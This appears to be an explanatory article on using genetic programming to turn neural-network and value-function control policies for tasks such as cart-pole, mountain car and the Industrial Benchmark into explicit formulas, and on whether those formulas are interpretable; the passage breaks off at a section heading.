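# Turning neural-network control policies into formulas with genetic programming, and whether the formulas are easier to interpret

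## Control policies, evolved formulas and what "interpretable" can mean

A control policy is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action. For example, a thermostat turns on the heat when the room is colder than the set temperature. For harder systems, engineers often train a neural network to serve as the policy. The network may control the system well, but it is hard to interpret because it consists of a long list of numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for mathematical formulas that can replace the network, often with genetic programming (GP), an evolutionary search that starts from random formulas and improves them by selection, recombination and mutation.

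*Derivation* uses GP to search for a formula that imitates a trained network, called the *source network*. Many papers call this distillation or extraction. *Direct search* uses GP to search for a formula that earns a high reward, without a source network. Both methods produce a *symbolic policy*, a policy written as one or more explicit expressions.

The interest in formulas as control policies is partly practical. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) argued that the experts who run systems such as gas and wind turbines are more likely to deploy a learned controller if they can understand it. Whether formulas provide that understanding is hard to settle, because "interpretable" covers several properties, and a formula can have some of them without the others.

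### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains policies from reward. At each time step, the policy receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the system, and outputs an action. The system then moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the move a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to a stop. Training aims to find a policy with a high average return over the possible starting states.

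The classic exercise is cart-pole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep upright a pole attached to it by a free hinge. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a version in the free software library Gymnasium, each action is a push of fixed strength to the left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed, so a perfect policy has a return of 500.

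In mountain car the policy drives an underpowered car out of a valley. The state is just position and velocity, and the actions are to accelerate left, to coast or to accelerate right. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* gives the physics in one line:

new velocity = old velocity + 0.001 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

with a push of −1, 0 or 1. Where the right-hand slope is steepest, gravity takes away 0.0025 per step and the engine gives back only 0.001. A car that starts at rest in the valley cannot simply drive up; it has to back up the left slope first and come down with some speed. Each step costs 1 until the car reaches the flag, with a limit of 200 steps, so a return of −110 means that the car needed 110 steps. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* the policy may choose any force between −1 and 1. It pays a small charge for large forces and collects 100 at the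 goal.

For their own continuous version of the mountain car problem, Hein and colleagues found a policy with a single variable, force = velocity. It pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling, which is enough to get it to the top of the hill. Better policies got there in fewer steps.

Versions of the same task differ a good deal, and returns from two papers are comparable only if the task, the limits and the discount are the same. The cart-pole of Hein and colleagues takes a continuous force of up to 10 newtons in either direction and tolerates a lean of 0.7 radians, about 40 degrees. The reward is 0 when the pole is near upright and the cart near the centre, −1 after a failure and −0.1 otherwise, so the best possible return is 0, whereas in Gymnasium it is 500. Hein and colleagues also discount rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, for some γ no greater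 than 1. In their mountain-car runs γ was 0.985 over 200 steps, so the last reward counted for about a twentieth of the first.

Two more tasks recur in this literature. The Farama Foundation's *Acrobot* is a chain of two links that hangs from a fixed point. The policy can apply torque only at the joint between the links, and must swing the free end above a given height in as few steps as possible. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) presents the Industrial Benchmark, which is designed to be as hard to control as a turbine but does not model any particular plant. It has three continuous controls, noise, delays and hidden variables, and the policy must balance fuel consumption against wear. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

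### Why a small network is hard to read

The source networks for the simple tasks are tiny by current standards. For cart-pole, Hein and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. If every neuron has an offset, the network has 171 adjustable numbers, few enough to fit on one page.

Printing the weights does not help much. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the four state variables by four weights, adds the products and an offset, and passes the sum through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out towards −1 and 1. Each neuron in the second layer does the same with the ten results of the first, and the output is a weighted sum of the second layer's results. Suppose someone wants to know whether the network pushes harder to the right when the pole leans one degree further right. The angle enters all ten neurons of the first layer, and how much each neuron's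 result changes depends on how flat its S-curve is at that point, which depends on the other three state variables. The ten changes then pass through a hundred connections and ten more S-curves, and some of them cancel. Neither the size nor the sign of any single weight is therefore enough to answer the question.

Such a network is not *decomposable*, a term Lipton (2016) uses in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* for a model in which each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. He warns that simpler models can also lack this property. For example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or immune deficiency.

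A neural network is already a formula and can be written out as one. Hein and colleagues calculated how large that formula would be as an *expression tree*, a drawing of a formula with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the leaves. Their count, which gives some operators more weight than others, is 2,471 for their cart-pole network and 1,581 for a similar mountain-car network. A tree cannot reuse an intermediate result, so each first-layer neuron appears ten times, once inside every second-layer neuron. The mountain-car formulas they print as alternatives score from 1 to 15 on the same count. Writing a policy as a formula therefore does not in itself make it easier to read, and the hope is to find a short formula.

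### How genetic programming finds a short one

GP begins with a population of random trees, built from a set of operators, the state variables, and constants within a range, all specified by the user. Hein and colleagues allowed arithmetic, absolute value, tanh, comparisons, logical operators and "if", with constants between −20 and 20. To grow a tree, the program picks a random depth, puts a random operator at the root, and fills the branches with operators until it reaches that depth, where it places only variables and constants. Many of the resulting formulas make no sense. Most GP systems redefine division so that dividing by zero gives a harmless value, because random formulas will eventually divide by zero.

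Next the program gives every tree a score, called its *fitness*. Derivation differs from direct search in that it scores a formula by how closely it reproduces the network's actions, rather than by the return the formula earns.

Selection is usually a tournament. The program draws a few trees at random, three in the work of Hein and colleagues, and the fittest becomes a parent. Only their fitness ranking matters, so one exceptionally good tree cannot fill the next generation with its offspring. A mediocre tree can also become a parent when it happens to be drawn with two worse ones.

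Parents then exchange branches, which is called *subtree crossover*. For example, two formulas for cart-pole might use θ for the pole's angle, ω for its angular velocity, x for the cart's position and v for its velocity. The first parent is 3θ + x. Its tree has five nodes, with a plus sign at the root, a multiplication sign on the left with the leaves 3 and θ below it, and the leaf x on the right. The second parent is v(ω + 0.5x), which has seven nodes: two multiplication signs, a plus sign, and the leaves v, ω, 0.5 and x. Crossover picks a node in each tree, say the leaf x in the first and the plus sign in the second, and swaps everything from those nodes downwards. This replaces one node in the first tree with five, so the first child is 3θ + ω + 0.5x, with nine nodes. The second child is vx, with three nodes, so the total is still twelve. The first child now responds to how fast the pole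 is falling, which 3θ + x did not, while the second contains nothing about the pole and will probably be eliminated before long.

Mutation changes a single tree. It may replace a branch with a new one, swap an operator so that 3θ becomes 3 + θ, or slightly change a constant. For each new generation, Hein and colleagues took 45 per cent of the trees from crossover, 5 per cent from copies of tournament winners, 10 per cent from trees with adjusted constants, 10 per cent from simplified trees, and 30 per cent from new random trees. They included so many new trees because smaller and less varied populations tended to settle too early on mediocre formulas.

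A formula with the right shape but the wrong constants can score worse than one with the wrong shape, and selection then discards it. In the original form of GP, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, constants were random numbers. Modern programs fit them by numerical optimisation (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025, *Call for Action*). PySR, Cranmer's open-source program, evolves a population without interruption for a long stretch, by default 300,000 mutations, then simplifies every formula, tunes its constants by a standard downhill method, and starts the next stretch (Cranmer, 2023, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*).

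Simplification replaces a branch with a shorter equivalent, for instance a sum of two constants with one constant. Cranmer gives a reason not to do this all the time. The expression x·x − x·x equals zero, so simplification would delete it, but a single mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y, which may be useful in the search. Even with simplification, formulas tend to grow. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, lists needless growth among the field's long-standing problems, and found that tuning the constants improves accuracy but can increase running time and lead to larger expressions.

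For this reason a GP run normally returns a set of formulas. The program keeps the best formula it has found at each level of complexity and drops any that a simpler formula equals or beats. The remaining formulas form the *Pareto front*, on which a more accurate formula is always a longer one. A person then chooses a formula from the front, often at the point where extra length adds little accuracy. Cranmer's program also penalises formulas whose length is currently too common in the population, so that short, crude formulas and long, accurate ones keep evolving together.

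### From a table of actions to a formula

When fitness measures closeness to given data, the procedure is called *symbolic regression*. Ordinary regression fits the coefficients of an equation whose form is chosen in advance, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches for the form. To derive a policy this way, one runs the source network, records the states it receives and the actions it gives, and runs the search on those records. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) automates these steps for networks built in PyTorch, a common programming library. It records the inputs and outputs of a chosen part of a network, passes them to PySR, and lets the user pick an equation from the front.

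Continuous actions are the simple case. For cart-pole with a variable force, each row of the table holds the four state variables and the force the network chose. GP searches for one formula in θ, ω, x and v that approximates this force, usually by minimizing the mean squared error. A task with three continuous controls, such as the Industrial Benchmark, needs three formulas.

Discrete actions need a detour, because "left", "coast" and "right" are not quantities. The usual solution is a score for each action. The policy computes all the scores and takes the action whose score is highest. Many networks already work like this inside, with one output per action, and Tan and colleagues fit a separate formula to each output. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a mountain-car policy of this kind:

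- accelerate left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- coast: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
- accelerate right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

They fitted their linear policies with ordinary statistical methods, not GP. An evolved policy has the same layout, but its three expressions need not be linear. Suppose the car is at −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, and rolling left at 0.02. The scores for accelerating left, coasting and accelerating right are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy accelerates left. If the car is rolling right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and the policy accelerates right. At 0.07 to the right, the top speed, coasting has the highest score by a narrow margin. Apart from this last case, the policy is close to the one-variable rule of accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, though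 few readers would see that from the coefficients alone.

The example also shows that regression error is an imperfect measure of how well the formulas choose actions, because only the order of the scores matters. Adding the same large error to every score leaves the chosen action unchanged. Where two scores almost tie, even a small error can lead to the wrong action. When there are just two actions, one formula is enough, and its sign decides between left and right.

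The choice of rows in the table matters as much as the search. Behaviour cloning uses only states that the source network visited itself, so the formula gets no guidance for situations that its own small errors may lead it into. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, adds such states and has the source network label them. Finding the best formula for a set of data is computationally hard in general, so GP returns the best formula it happened to find, which may not be the best one possible. When Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 methods on 24 datasets, thirty times each, no method did best on every dataset.

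### Return, fidelity, complexity, readability

Researchers can evaluate a symbolic policy in four ways. Its return measures how well it controls the system. Its *fidelity* is how closely its actions match the source network's on a stated set of inputs. Its *complexity* is a count of its parts, which measures how short it is. The fourth test is whether a person can read it. Papers often report only one of these and let the reader assume the rest, which is a mistake because a policy can do well on one and poorly on another.

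A formula can score well on either return or fidelity without scoring well on the other. The rule force = velocity gets the mountain car to the top, though it isn't derived from any network. A cart-pole formula that agrees with its source network in 99 states out of 100 would still make about five wrong pushes over 500 steps. These would do no harm while the pole is upright and nearly still, but one may end the episode if the pole is at eleven degrees and falling. Average agreement over states counts both kinds of error equally.

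Complexity is the easiest to measure, so it often stands in for readability. By default, PySR counts the nodes of the tree, whatever they contain. It gives sin(cos(sin θ)) four nodes and 3θ + ω five, yet most people would find the second far easier to follow. Cranmer, PySR's author, acknowledges the problem. He argues that the best definition of a simple expression is the one the user finds most interpretable, and that a function familiar to a particle physicist may baffle someone who studies fluids. PySR therefore lets users set their own count. This makes the measure more sensible, but it is still a guess about what people find readable. Checking it requires testing people, for example by asking them questions about what a formula will output, as in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020).

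### Two senses of simulatability

The most useful definition of readability for this purpose is *simulatability*, also from Lipton. In the strictest sense, he writes, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and the person should also be able to take an input and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The first requirement concerns the size of the whole model and the second the work behind a single prediction, and Lipton noted that a model can meet one without the other. Kohler and colleagues apply the same distinction to policies, separating how hard it is to reproduce one decision from how hard it is to read the entire policy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead combines the two in one definition, and identifies short expressions as the way symbolic regression is meant to satisfy it.

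Decision trees show the disagreement best. A decision tree is a branching list of yes-or-no tests, and a full tree ten tests deep contains 1,023 of them. A person can easily simulate such a tree for one state by answering ten tests, but has no hope of simulating it as a whole, which would require reading all 1,023. Lipton concluded that no class of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

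With formulas, the gap between the effort of reading a policy and the effort of working out one decision is usually narrower, since a person who computes 3θ + ω + 0.5x has to use every part of it. The gap widens when a formula contains "if", because each decision then needs only one of the branches. Computing can also take more effort than reading, as with tanh(ω/θ), which is quick to read but tedious to compute by hand. With many discrete actions, a single decision requires computing all the score formulas.

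Lipton was writing mainly about models that make single predictions, and he set reinforcement learning aside. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state in which it acts next. Someone may be able to compute 3θ + ω + 0.5x in a few seconds for any state and explain every term, but still not know whether the cart will have run off the track by step 300.

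## Before 2018: formulas evolved for control tasks

GP first produced control formulas by searching for them directly, rather than by imitating an existing controller. In *Cart centering and broom balancing by genetically breeding populations*, Koza and Keane (1990) looked for programs that would solve two problems in the shortest possible time. In cart centring, the program has to bring a moving cart to rest at a given point. Broom balancing is a version of cart-pole. In both, the program reads the state variables and chooses only the direction of a force of fixed strength (*bang-bang* control). The textbook solution to cart centring is to push at full force towards the centre and reverse as soon as the remaining distance equals the stopping distance v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the acceleration that the force can produce. Koza and Keane's programs could express a rule of this kind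 because they could combine arithmetic, conditions and mathematical functions.

Koza scored each program by the time it took, so he needed a simulator to run it in but no examples of correct actions. He returned to broom balancing in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, and others compared their results with his. For example, *Automatic Generation of Nonlinear Optimal Control Laws for Broom Balancing* (1998) compares his controllers with laws evolved for a broom in three dimensions.

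### Equations for a swinging pole

By 1998 researchers were also evolving formulas for the size of the force. In *Generating Equations with Genetic Programming for Control of a Movable Inverted Pendulum*, Shimooka and Fujimoto (1999) evolved equations to keep the pole standing and drive the cart to a target position. The best equations first moved the cart away from the target, so that the pole leaned towards the target, and then moved the cart after the pole.

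In a follow-up, *Generating Robust Control Equations with Genetic Programming*, Shimooka and Fujimoto started with the pole hanging down, so the equation also had to swing it up. A single simulation from this position gave no usable equation, so they added a second that started with the pole roughly upright and the cart ten metres from its target. The fitness function combined the pole's angle, the cart's distance, the time to come to rest and penalties for leaving the permitted range into one number, using ten weights, three limits and two tolerances, all set by hand.

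Of thirty runs, twelve produced an equation that swung the pole up and kept it there. Only six of the twelve give zero force when the pole is upright and at rest on the target, which the system needs to stay there. Five proved asymptotically stable, meaning that the system returns to that position after any small enough disturbance. The sixth divides by zero at that point, and the GP program had defined the result of such a division as 1, which made the equation impossible to analyse.

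The most robust equation, by the authors' ranking, is

force = 5ω + sin ω + v + θ(θ − 3.03) + 25.15 sin θ − 0.25 sin(θd) + 0.33d

where d is the cart's distance from the target and the other letters are those of the cart-pole example above. Near the upright position sin θ is almost θ and products of small numbers hardly count, so the equation reduces to roughly 22θ + 6ω + v + 0.33d. This can be read. If the cart is to the right of its target, d is positive and the last term pushes the cart further right. The pole then tips left, θ becomes negative, and the much larger first term drives the cart left, towards the target. It is the same manoeuvre that the earlier equations had found.

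The runner-up contains the sine of a cosine of a quotient, with another cosine of a cosine in the denominator, and few people would learn anything from reading it. When the pole hangs at rest on the target, it applies about 82 newtons to a one-kilogram cart, and Shimooka and Fujimoto conceded that the initial force was too large for a real machine. Yet it worked with carts from 50 to 120 per cent of the assumed mass, while the readable equation worked only from 94 to 101 per cent. They called both equations robust enough for the real world, which is hard to accept for the readable one because it may fail if the cart is 2 per cent too heavy.

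Having an equation did let them analyze stability. They had earlier evolved neural networks for the same task, but these switched the force on and off too fast to be feasible and coped badly with changed conditions. A stability result holds for all small disturbances, whereas simulation covers only the cases that are run. This matters because an evolved controller is fitted to its test. In *Genetic programming for the minimum time swing up and balance control* (2017), all 50 runs evolved a controller that kept the acrobot balanced for as long as the fitness function measured, but only 47 produced one that kept it balanced for an extended period.

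### Short formulas as a definition of interpretability

Koza, Shimooka and Fujimoto aimed to produce good controllers. In 2012, Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues aimed instead for interpretable policies in *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas*, arguing that people distrust policies they cannot understand, especially in medicine. Because they needed a definition that a computer could apply, they called a policy interpretable if a short formula, with few operators, variables and constants, could describe it.

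Maes and colleagues' formulas score actions, like the mountain-car policy above, but a single formula scores every action because the action is one of its variables. They limited their formulas to five or six symbols, so they could list every formula and didn't need evolution. One simple task with two state variables has 106,856 formulas of up to five symbols. They worked out which action each formula chooses in 100 sample states, grouped the formulas that always agreed, and kept the shortest in each group, which left 907 policies.

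To find the best policy, they treated the choice as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each policy is a machine, and playing it means simulating one episode. The program plays the policy with the highest sum of two numbers: its average return so far, and 2 divided by the number of times it has been played, which favors policies with few trials. After a million episodes, or ten million for the six-symbol formulas, the program selects the policy with the highest average return. The fitness is just the return, with no hand-made weights beyond the reward function, but the search needs so much simulation that the hardest case, a bicycle-balancing task, took about 17 days.

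On a car-on-the-hill task, the best five-symbol formula was u/(2 − s), where s is the car's speed and u is a push of −4 or 4. The policy chooses the push that gives the formula the higher value. Because the denominator changes sign at a speed of 2, the policy accelerates to the right below that speed and brakes above it. It scored 0.101, against 0.29 for fitted Q iteration, a standard method that uses large ensembles of regression trees. Formulas that could also use the simulator's prediction of the next state came close, at 0.282, but such a policy needs the simulator every time it acts. On the acrobot, five symbols were too few. The best formula was the constant 1, which gives all actions the same score, so the policy chooses at random.

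Maes and colleagues also found a drug policy for a simulated HIV patient, √E′/ln(T₁′), where E′ and T₁′ are the next concentrations of two kinds of immune cell. They interpreted it as strengthening the immune response without adding too many of the cells that the virus infects. They thought doctors might be interested but did not ask any. They also did not test their definition of interpretable formulas as small ones, although even a five-symbol formula like u/(2 − s) can take some effort to understand. The same assumption appears in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents the method as a search for an interpretable policy in the form of a small formula.

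### Why a table of values gives jerky control

A group in Delft and Prague came to formulas from a different complaint, which was about the quality of control. Eduard Alibekov, Jiří Kubalík and Robert Babuška worked with *value functions*. The value V of a state is the return that the best policy would collect from there on. Given V and a model of the system, no separate policy is necessary. The controller tries each possible input u in the model, sees which next state it leads to, and applies the input with the highest

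reward + γ × V(next state)

where γ is the discount. In effect the system climbs a hill whose height is V.

However, V is known only approximately. The group computed it at the points of a grid, 21 by 21 for a pendulum, and interpolated between them, which leaves ridges and kinks in the surface. Near the goal, the controller moves the system across a ridge, where the uphill direction reverses, and then moves it back. This makes the input switch back and forth, which control engineers call chattering. The controller also chooses from a handful of fixed inputs, which may not include the one that would hold the system exactly at the goal, leaving a steady-state error.

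Giving the controller a finer choice of inputs does not fix this. In *Policy Derivation Methods for Critic-Only Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces*, Alibekov, Kubalík and Babuška (2018) increased the number of voltages available to the pendulum controller from five to 27, and the average return fell from −1,288 to −2,583. With finer voltage steps, the controller followed the false ridge more closely and moved towards the goal more slowly, so the surface itself had to be smoother.

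### A formula that only has to rank the inputs

One remedy is to fit a formula to V by symbolic regression, since a formula made of sums, products and sines is smooth. Alibekov, Kubalík and Babuška (2016), in *Symbolic Method for Deriving Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that such a formula can have almost the same shape as V and still yield a very different policy, because the controller chooses its input only by the order of the values, as with action scores.

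They therefore evolved a *proxy*, a formula that need not resemble V as long as it gives its highest value to the state that the correct input leads to, where the correct input is the one the numerical value function prefers. For every sampled state, a candidate loses a point for each wrong input it ranks first, and slightly more if it fails to rank the correct one first. Errors near the goal count more. The controller tries the inputs in the model and applies the one that gives the highest proxy value. The group also excluded division from any part of the formula containing a state variable, which avoids the kind of artefact that had spoiled Shimooka and Fujimoto's sixth equation.

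They tried this on two simulated tasks, with 50 random starts each. In one, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum in one go must first swing it back and forth. In the other, two electromagnets pull a steel ball along a rail to a set position. Returns closer to zero are better. The proxy did better than the numerical value function on the ball task, with an average return of −79.9 compared with −106.6, but worse on the pendulum task, with −2,452 compared with −642.

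Yet the pendulum proxy was correct in 88.8 per cent of the sampled states, close to the 89.7 per cent for the ball. Alibekov and colleagues traced the failure to two sampled states near the upright position, where a wrong choice kept the pendulum from reaching the goal. They then built a hybrid that used the proxy wherever it had been correct in the nearest sampled state and the old value function elsewhere. It scored −602 on the pendulum and −78 on the ball. But the hybrid is not a formula, because it still needs the whole numerical table. The magnet currents also kept chattering, because a proxy that depends only on the next state cannot penalise abrupt inputs.

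### Writing down the policy itself

Kubalík, Alibekov and Babuška (2017), in *Optimal Control via Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Policy Approximation*, dropped the detour through values. For a simulated robot arm with one joint, they computed the best voltage at 361 grid points and interpolated, which gave a policy that worked but made the voltage oscillate. GP then searched for a formula that reproduced this policy. They fitted only the steep region between full positive and full negative voltage, clipped the rest, and gave an error at the target angle ten times the normal weight, to keep the steady-state error small. For a target of −0.70 radians, with α for the arm's angle and ω for its angular velocity, one result was

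voltage = −21.53α − 2.05ω − 12.86 sin(α + 0.58) − 18.97

limited to 10 volts either way. An engineer will recognise the first two terms as a PD controller, the standard design that responds in proportion to the position and its rate of change. All three formulas in the paper contain one, plus a nonlinear correction.

Across a hundred simulations for each of three target angles, the formulas had an average return of −342.37, compared with −342.33 for the interpolated policy. The mean angle error was 0.20 radians for both. The formulas did not improve the return, but they removed the oscillation of the voltage. Each formula serves one target angle, and the authors picked the examples by hand from repeated runs. The formulas were already derived from an existing policy, but that policy was a grid of numbers. Hein and colleagues tried the same approach with a neural network in 2018.

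In their 2018 paper Alibekov and colleagues went back to fitting V directly, in spite of their earlier warning, and added a second remedy. The controller draws a smooth curve through the scores of a grid of inputs and applies the input at its peak, so that it is no longer confined to fixed steps. The average returns were:

| Task | Numerical V, fixed inputs | Formula for V, fixed inputs | Formula for V, continuous inputs |
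|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −1,288 | −1,041 | −837 |
| Double pendulum | −870 | −573 | −545 |
| Ball, two magnets | −14.4 | −9.5 | −9.3 |
| Ball, five magnets | −35.9 | −16.0 | too slow to run |

The formula improved the return on every task, even with the old inputs. Eliminating the steady-state error required both the formula and continuous inputs. The pendulum's final distance from the goal rose from 0.049 to 0.090 with the formula alone, then fell to 0.0000 when the inputs were also made continuous. For five magnets, a numerical optimiser that uses the formula's derivatives achieved a return of −12.6 in under 3 per cent of the original computing time.

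An analytic function can therefore replace a numerical approximator and control more smoothly, often with a higher return. The table shows only the best formula from several runs, so we can't tell from it how reliably GP finds such a function. *Proxy Functions for Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by the same three authors, reports that fitting an existing value function directly was difficult, because a formula with a very low error could still produce a poor policy.

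### A hundred constants

In *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues (2019) worked without a numerical value function. Their most reliable method starts from V = 0, computes what each sampled state would be worth after one well-chosen step, and evolves a formula to fit those values. It then repeats the process with the new formula, for 50 iterations. On the pendulum, 28 of 30 runs found a formula that succeeded from every starting state tested, and one formula also worked on a real pendulum. The median return was −10.0, slightly below the numerical baseline's −9.3. On the double pendulum, no variant succeeded from every starting state in more than 5 of 30 runs, though the baseline succeeded from only 3 of 13 starting states.

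Kubalík and colleagues' abstract describes these value functions as "compact, human-readable and mathematically tractable". The pendulum formula printed as an example has 100 numerical parameters and fills about ten lines with nested square roots, cubes and sixth powers. It is compact compared with the networks they cite, which have 3,791 and 122,101 parameters. But the formula is a value function, not a policy, so to predict what the controller will do, a person would have to work out where each of eleven voltages takes the pendulum, evaluate the formula at all eleven results, and add the rewards. The controller makes this decision twenty times a second, and nobody could simulate it by hand in reasonable time. Kubalík and colleagues did not test whether reading the formula helped anyone understand the pendulum or its controller. The robot-arm paper also calls its much shorter formulas readable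 without testing them on readers.

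## 2018: copying a network compared with evolving a formula on a learned model

The Delft and Prague group had used GP to copy a grid of numbers. Hein and colleagues, at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, used it to copy a neural network, and compared the resulting formulas with ones evolved directly to maximize return on the same tasks. The directly evolved formulas controlled better on all three tasks, slightly on mountain car and by a wide margin on the Industrial Benchmark. Hein and colleagues concluded that imitation works only for small and simple problems, but their experiment can't support a claim that broad.

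The design reflects the constraints of running a gas or wind turbine. Experts build the low-level controllers that keep the machine safe and stable, but operators often rely on their own experience for the high-level strategy. They cannot let a half-trained policy experiment on a turbine, and they rarely have an exact simulator, which rules out the methods of Koza and of Maes and colleagues. They do have logs of how the machine has behaved, and learning from such logs alone is called batch, or offline, reinforcement learning.

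### One learned simulator for three policies

Hein and colleagues first trained a *world model*, a learned predictor of the system's next state, on the log. For mountain car and cart-pole, the log held 10,000 transitions from random actions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. One small neural network per state variable learned to predict that variable's change in one step, and a separate network learned to predict the reward. To simulate an episode, the program feeds a state and an action to these networks, adds the predicted changes to the state, and repeats from the new state.

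In the Industrial Benchmark, the six quantities that a policy can observe are not enough to determine what happens next. The world model therefore consisted of recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, and the policies could use the last 30 observations, or 180 numbers.

Hein and colleagues produced three policies from each world model. The first was a neural network trained for high return on the model. The second was a formula that GP evolved for high return on the same model, a method they call *genetic programming for reinforcement learning* (GPRL). The third was a formula that GP evolved to reproduce the trained network's actions in episodes on the world model. They then tested all three on what they call the real dynamics, which for these tasks means the original benchmark program, not a physical machine.

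### What each search rewarded

GPRL scores a formula π by its simulated return. From a start state s,

R(s, π) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) × r_T

At each of the T steps the formula supplies the action, and the world model supplies the next state and the reward r. The fitness is the average over a fixed set S of start states, with weights w(s) for how probable each one is:

F(π) = (1/|S|) × Σ w(s) × R(s, π)

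GPRL maximises F. The imitation search instead minimises

E(π) = average error between π(s) and â(s) over the recorded states s

where â(s) is the network's action. Hein and colleagues describe this only as "some regression error", without specifying whether they squared the differences. Neither the reward nor the next state appears in E, so the search has no information about which errors matter.

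The searches were otherwise alike. Both used the operators listed earlier and limited trees to five levels and a complexity of 100. Hein and colleagues took the complexity weights from Eureqa, a commercial program for symbolic regression. Variables, constants, additions, subtractions and multiplications count 1 each; divisions count 2; logical operators, tanh and absolute value count 4; and "if" counts 5. The formula 3θ + ω + 0.5x therefore scores 9, the same as its number of nodes, while tanh(ω/θ) scores 8 although it has only four nodes. The weighted score is closer than a plain node count to the effort of working out a formula by hand. The weights are still a convention, and Hein and colleagues suggest that the experts who will receive the formulas could set their own.

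In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Policies by Evolutionary Computation*, Hein (2019) repeated the comparison with smaller source networks. One of them, for cart-pole, has a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. Each neuron adds 21 to the count: four for tanh, twelve for multiplying four variables by four weights, four for the additions and one for the offset. Connecting it to the output takes another weight and multiplication, which makes 23. The total for all 20 neurons, the additions that join them and a final offset is 481.

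Each search in the 2018 study ran ten times per task, for 1,000 generations. The sizes were:

| Task | GPRL: formulas per generation | GPRL: start states | Imitation: formulas per generation | Imitation: recorded samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70,000 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Industrial Benchmark | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

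The imitation search had ten times as many formulas in each generation as the GPRL search. It did not necessarily use more computing time, because scoring one GPRL formula for mountain car takes up to 200,000 simulated steps. But Hein and colleagues stopped both searches once further generations brought no substantial improvement, so the imitations did not fail because too few formulas were tried.

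### From near parity to breakdown

Hein and colleagues report penalties, which are returns with the sign reversed, so lower is better. These are the figures for the source networks on the world model:

| Task | Steps | Discount γ | Penalty | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 200 | 0.985 | 41.0 | 1,581 |
| Cart-pole | 100 | 0.97 | 27.1 | 2,471 |
| Industrial Benchmark | 100 | 1 | 165.5 | 43,617 |

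Under the article's reward function for cart-pole, a policy that never lets the pole fall receives a penalty of at most 0.1 per step, or about 3.2 over a discounted episode, so a successful policy could not have a penalty of 27. The thesis gives 1.8 for a comparable network. The article's cart-pole penalties are therefore presumably on some other scale, and only the differences between policies are informative.

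On mountain car, the two searches produced formulas that performed similarly. At complexity 5 and above, GPRL's formulas had a median penalty of 41.8 on the world model, slightly worse than the network. The best imitations had a median action error of 0.028, which is small for actions between −1 and 1. On the true dynamics, GPRL's formulas were slightly better on average than the imitations at every level of complexity, but Hein and colleagues acknowledged that imitation can work for this task.

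The simplest formula GPRL found, with a complexity of 1, was force = velocity. It works because an engine adds energy to a car whenever it pushes in the direction of travel. Gravity only converts speed to height and back, so the car climbs a little further on each swing until it clears the hill. In the thesis, all ten runs produced a one-variable policy with a penalty of 42.87, while formulas of complexity 7 reached about 41.5. Allowing for the discount, the one-variable policy takes roughly four extra steps in a climb of about 65.

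Reading the formula also reveals a flaw. A car at rest at the very bottom of the valley never moves, because the formula gives no push when velocity is zero. Average performance over many start states would hardly show this, since a car released anywhere else on the slope starts rolling by itself.

On cart-pole, GPRL did better than imitation. Its ten runs produced almost the same Pareto front. On the world model, its formulas below complexity 5 were clearly worse than the network, but from complexity 13 their median penalty was 27.5 or less, close to the network's 27.1. The imitation runs varied much more, and Hein and colleagues suspected that the network's output was too nonlinear for GP to follow easily. On the true dynamics, GPRL's formulas had lower penalties than the imitations at almost every complexity and varied less from run to run. From complexity 11, the median GPRL formula also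 beat the network, which it had trailed on the world model.

For the Industrial Benchmark, Hein and colleagues ran the imitation search separately for each of the three controls (velocity, gain and shift), then combined the formulas to minimize their summed error at each level of complexity. On the true dynamics, the resulting policies suffered what they call a "complete performance breakdown". GPRL's median front was worse than the network on the world model, but on the true dynamics its formulas beat the network from complexity 11 upwards.

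### Why a short formula can beat the network

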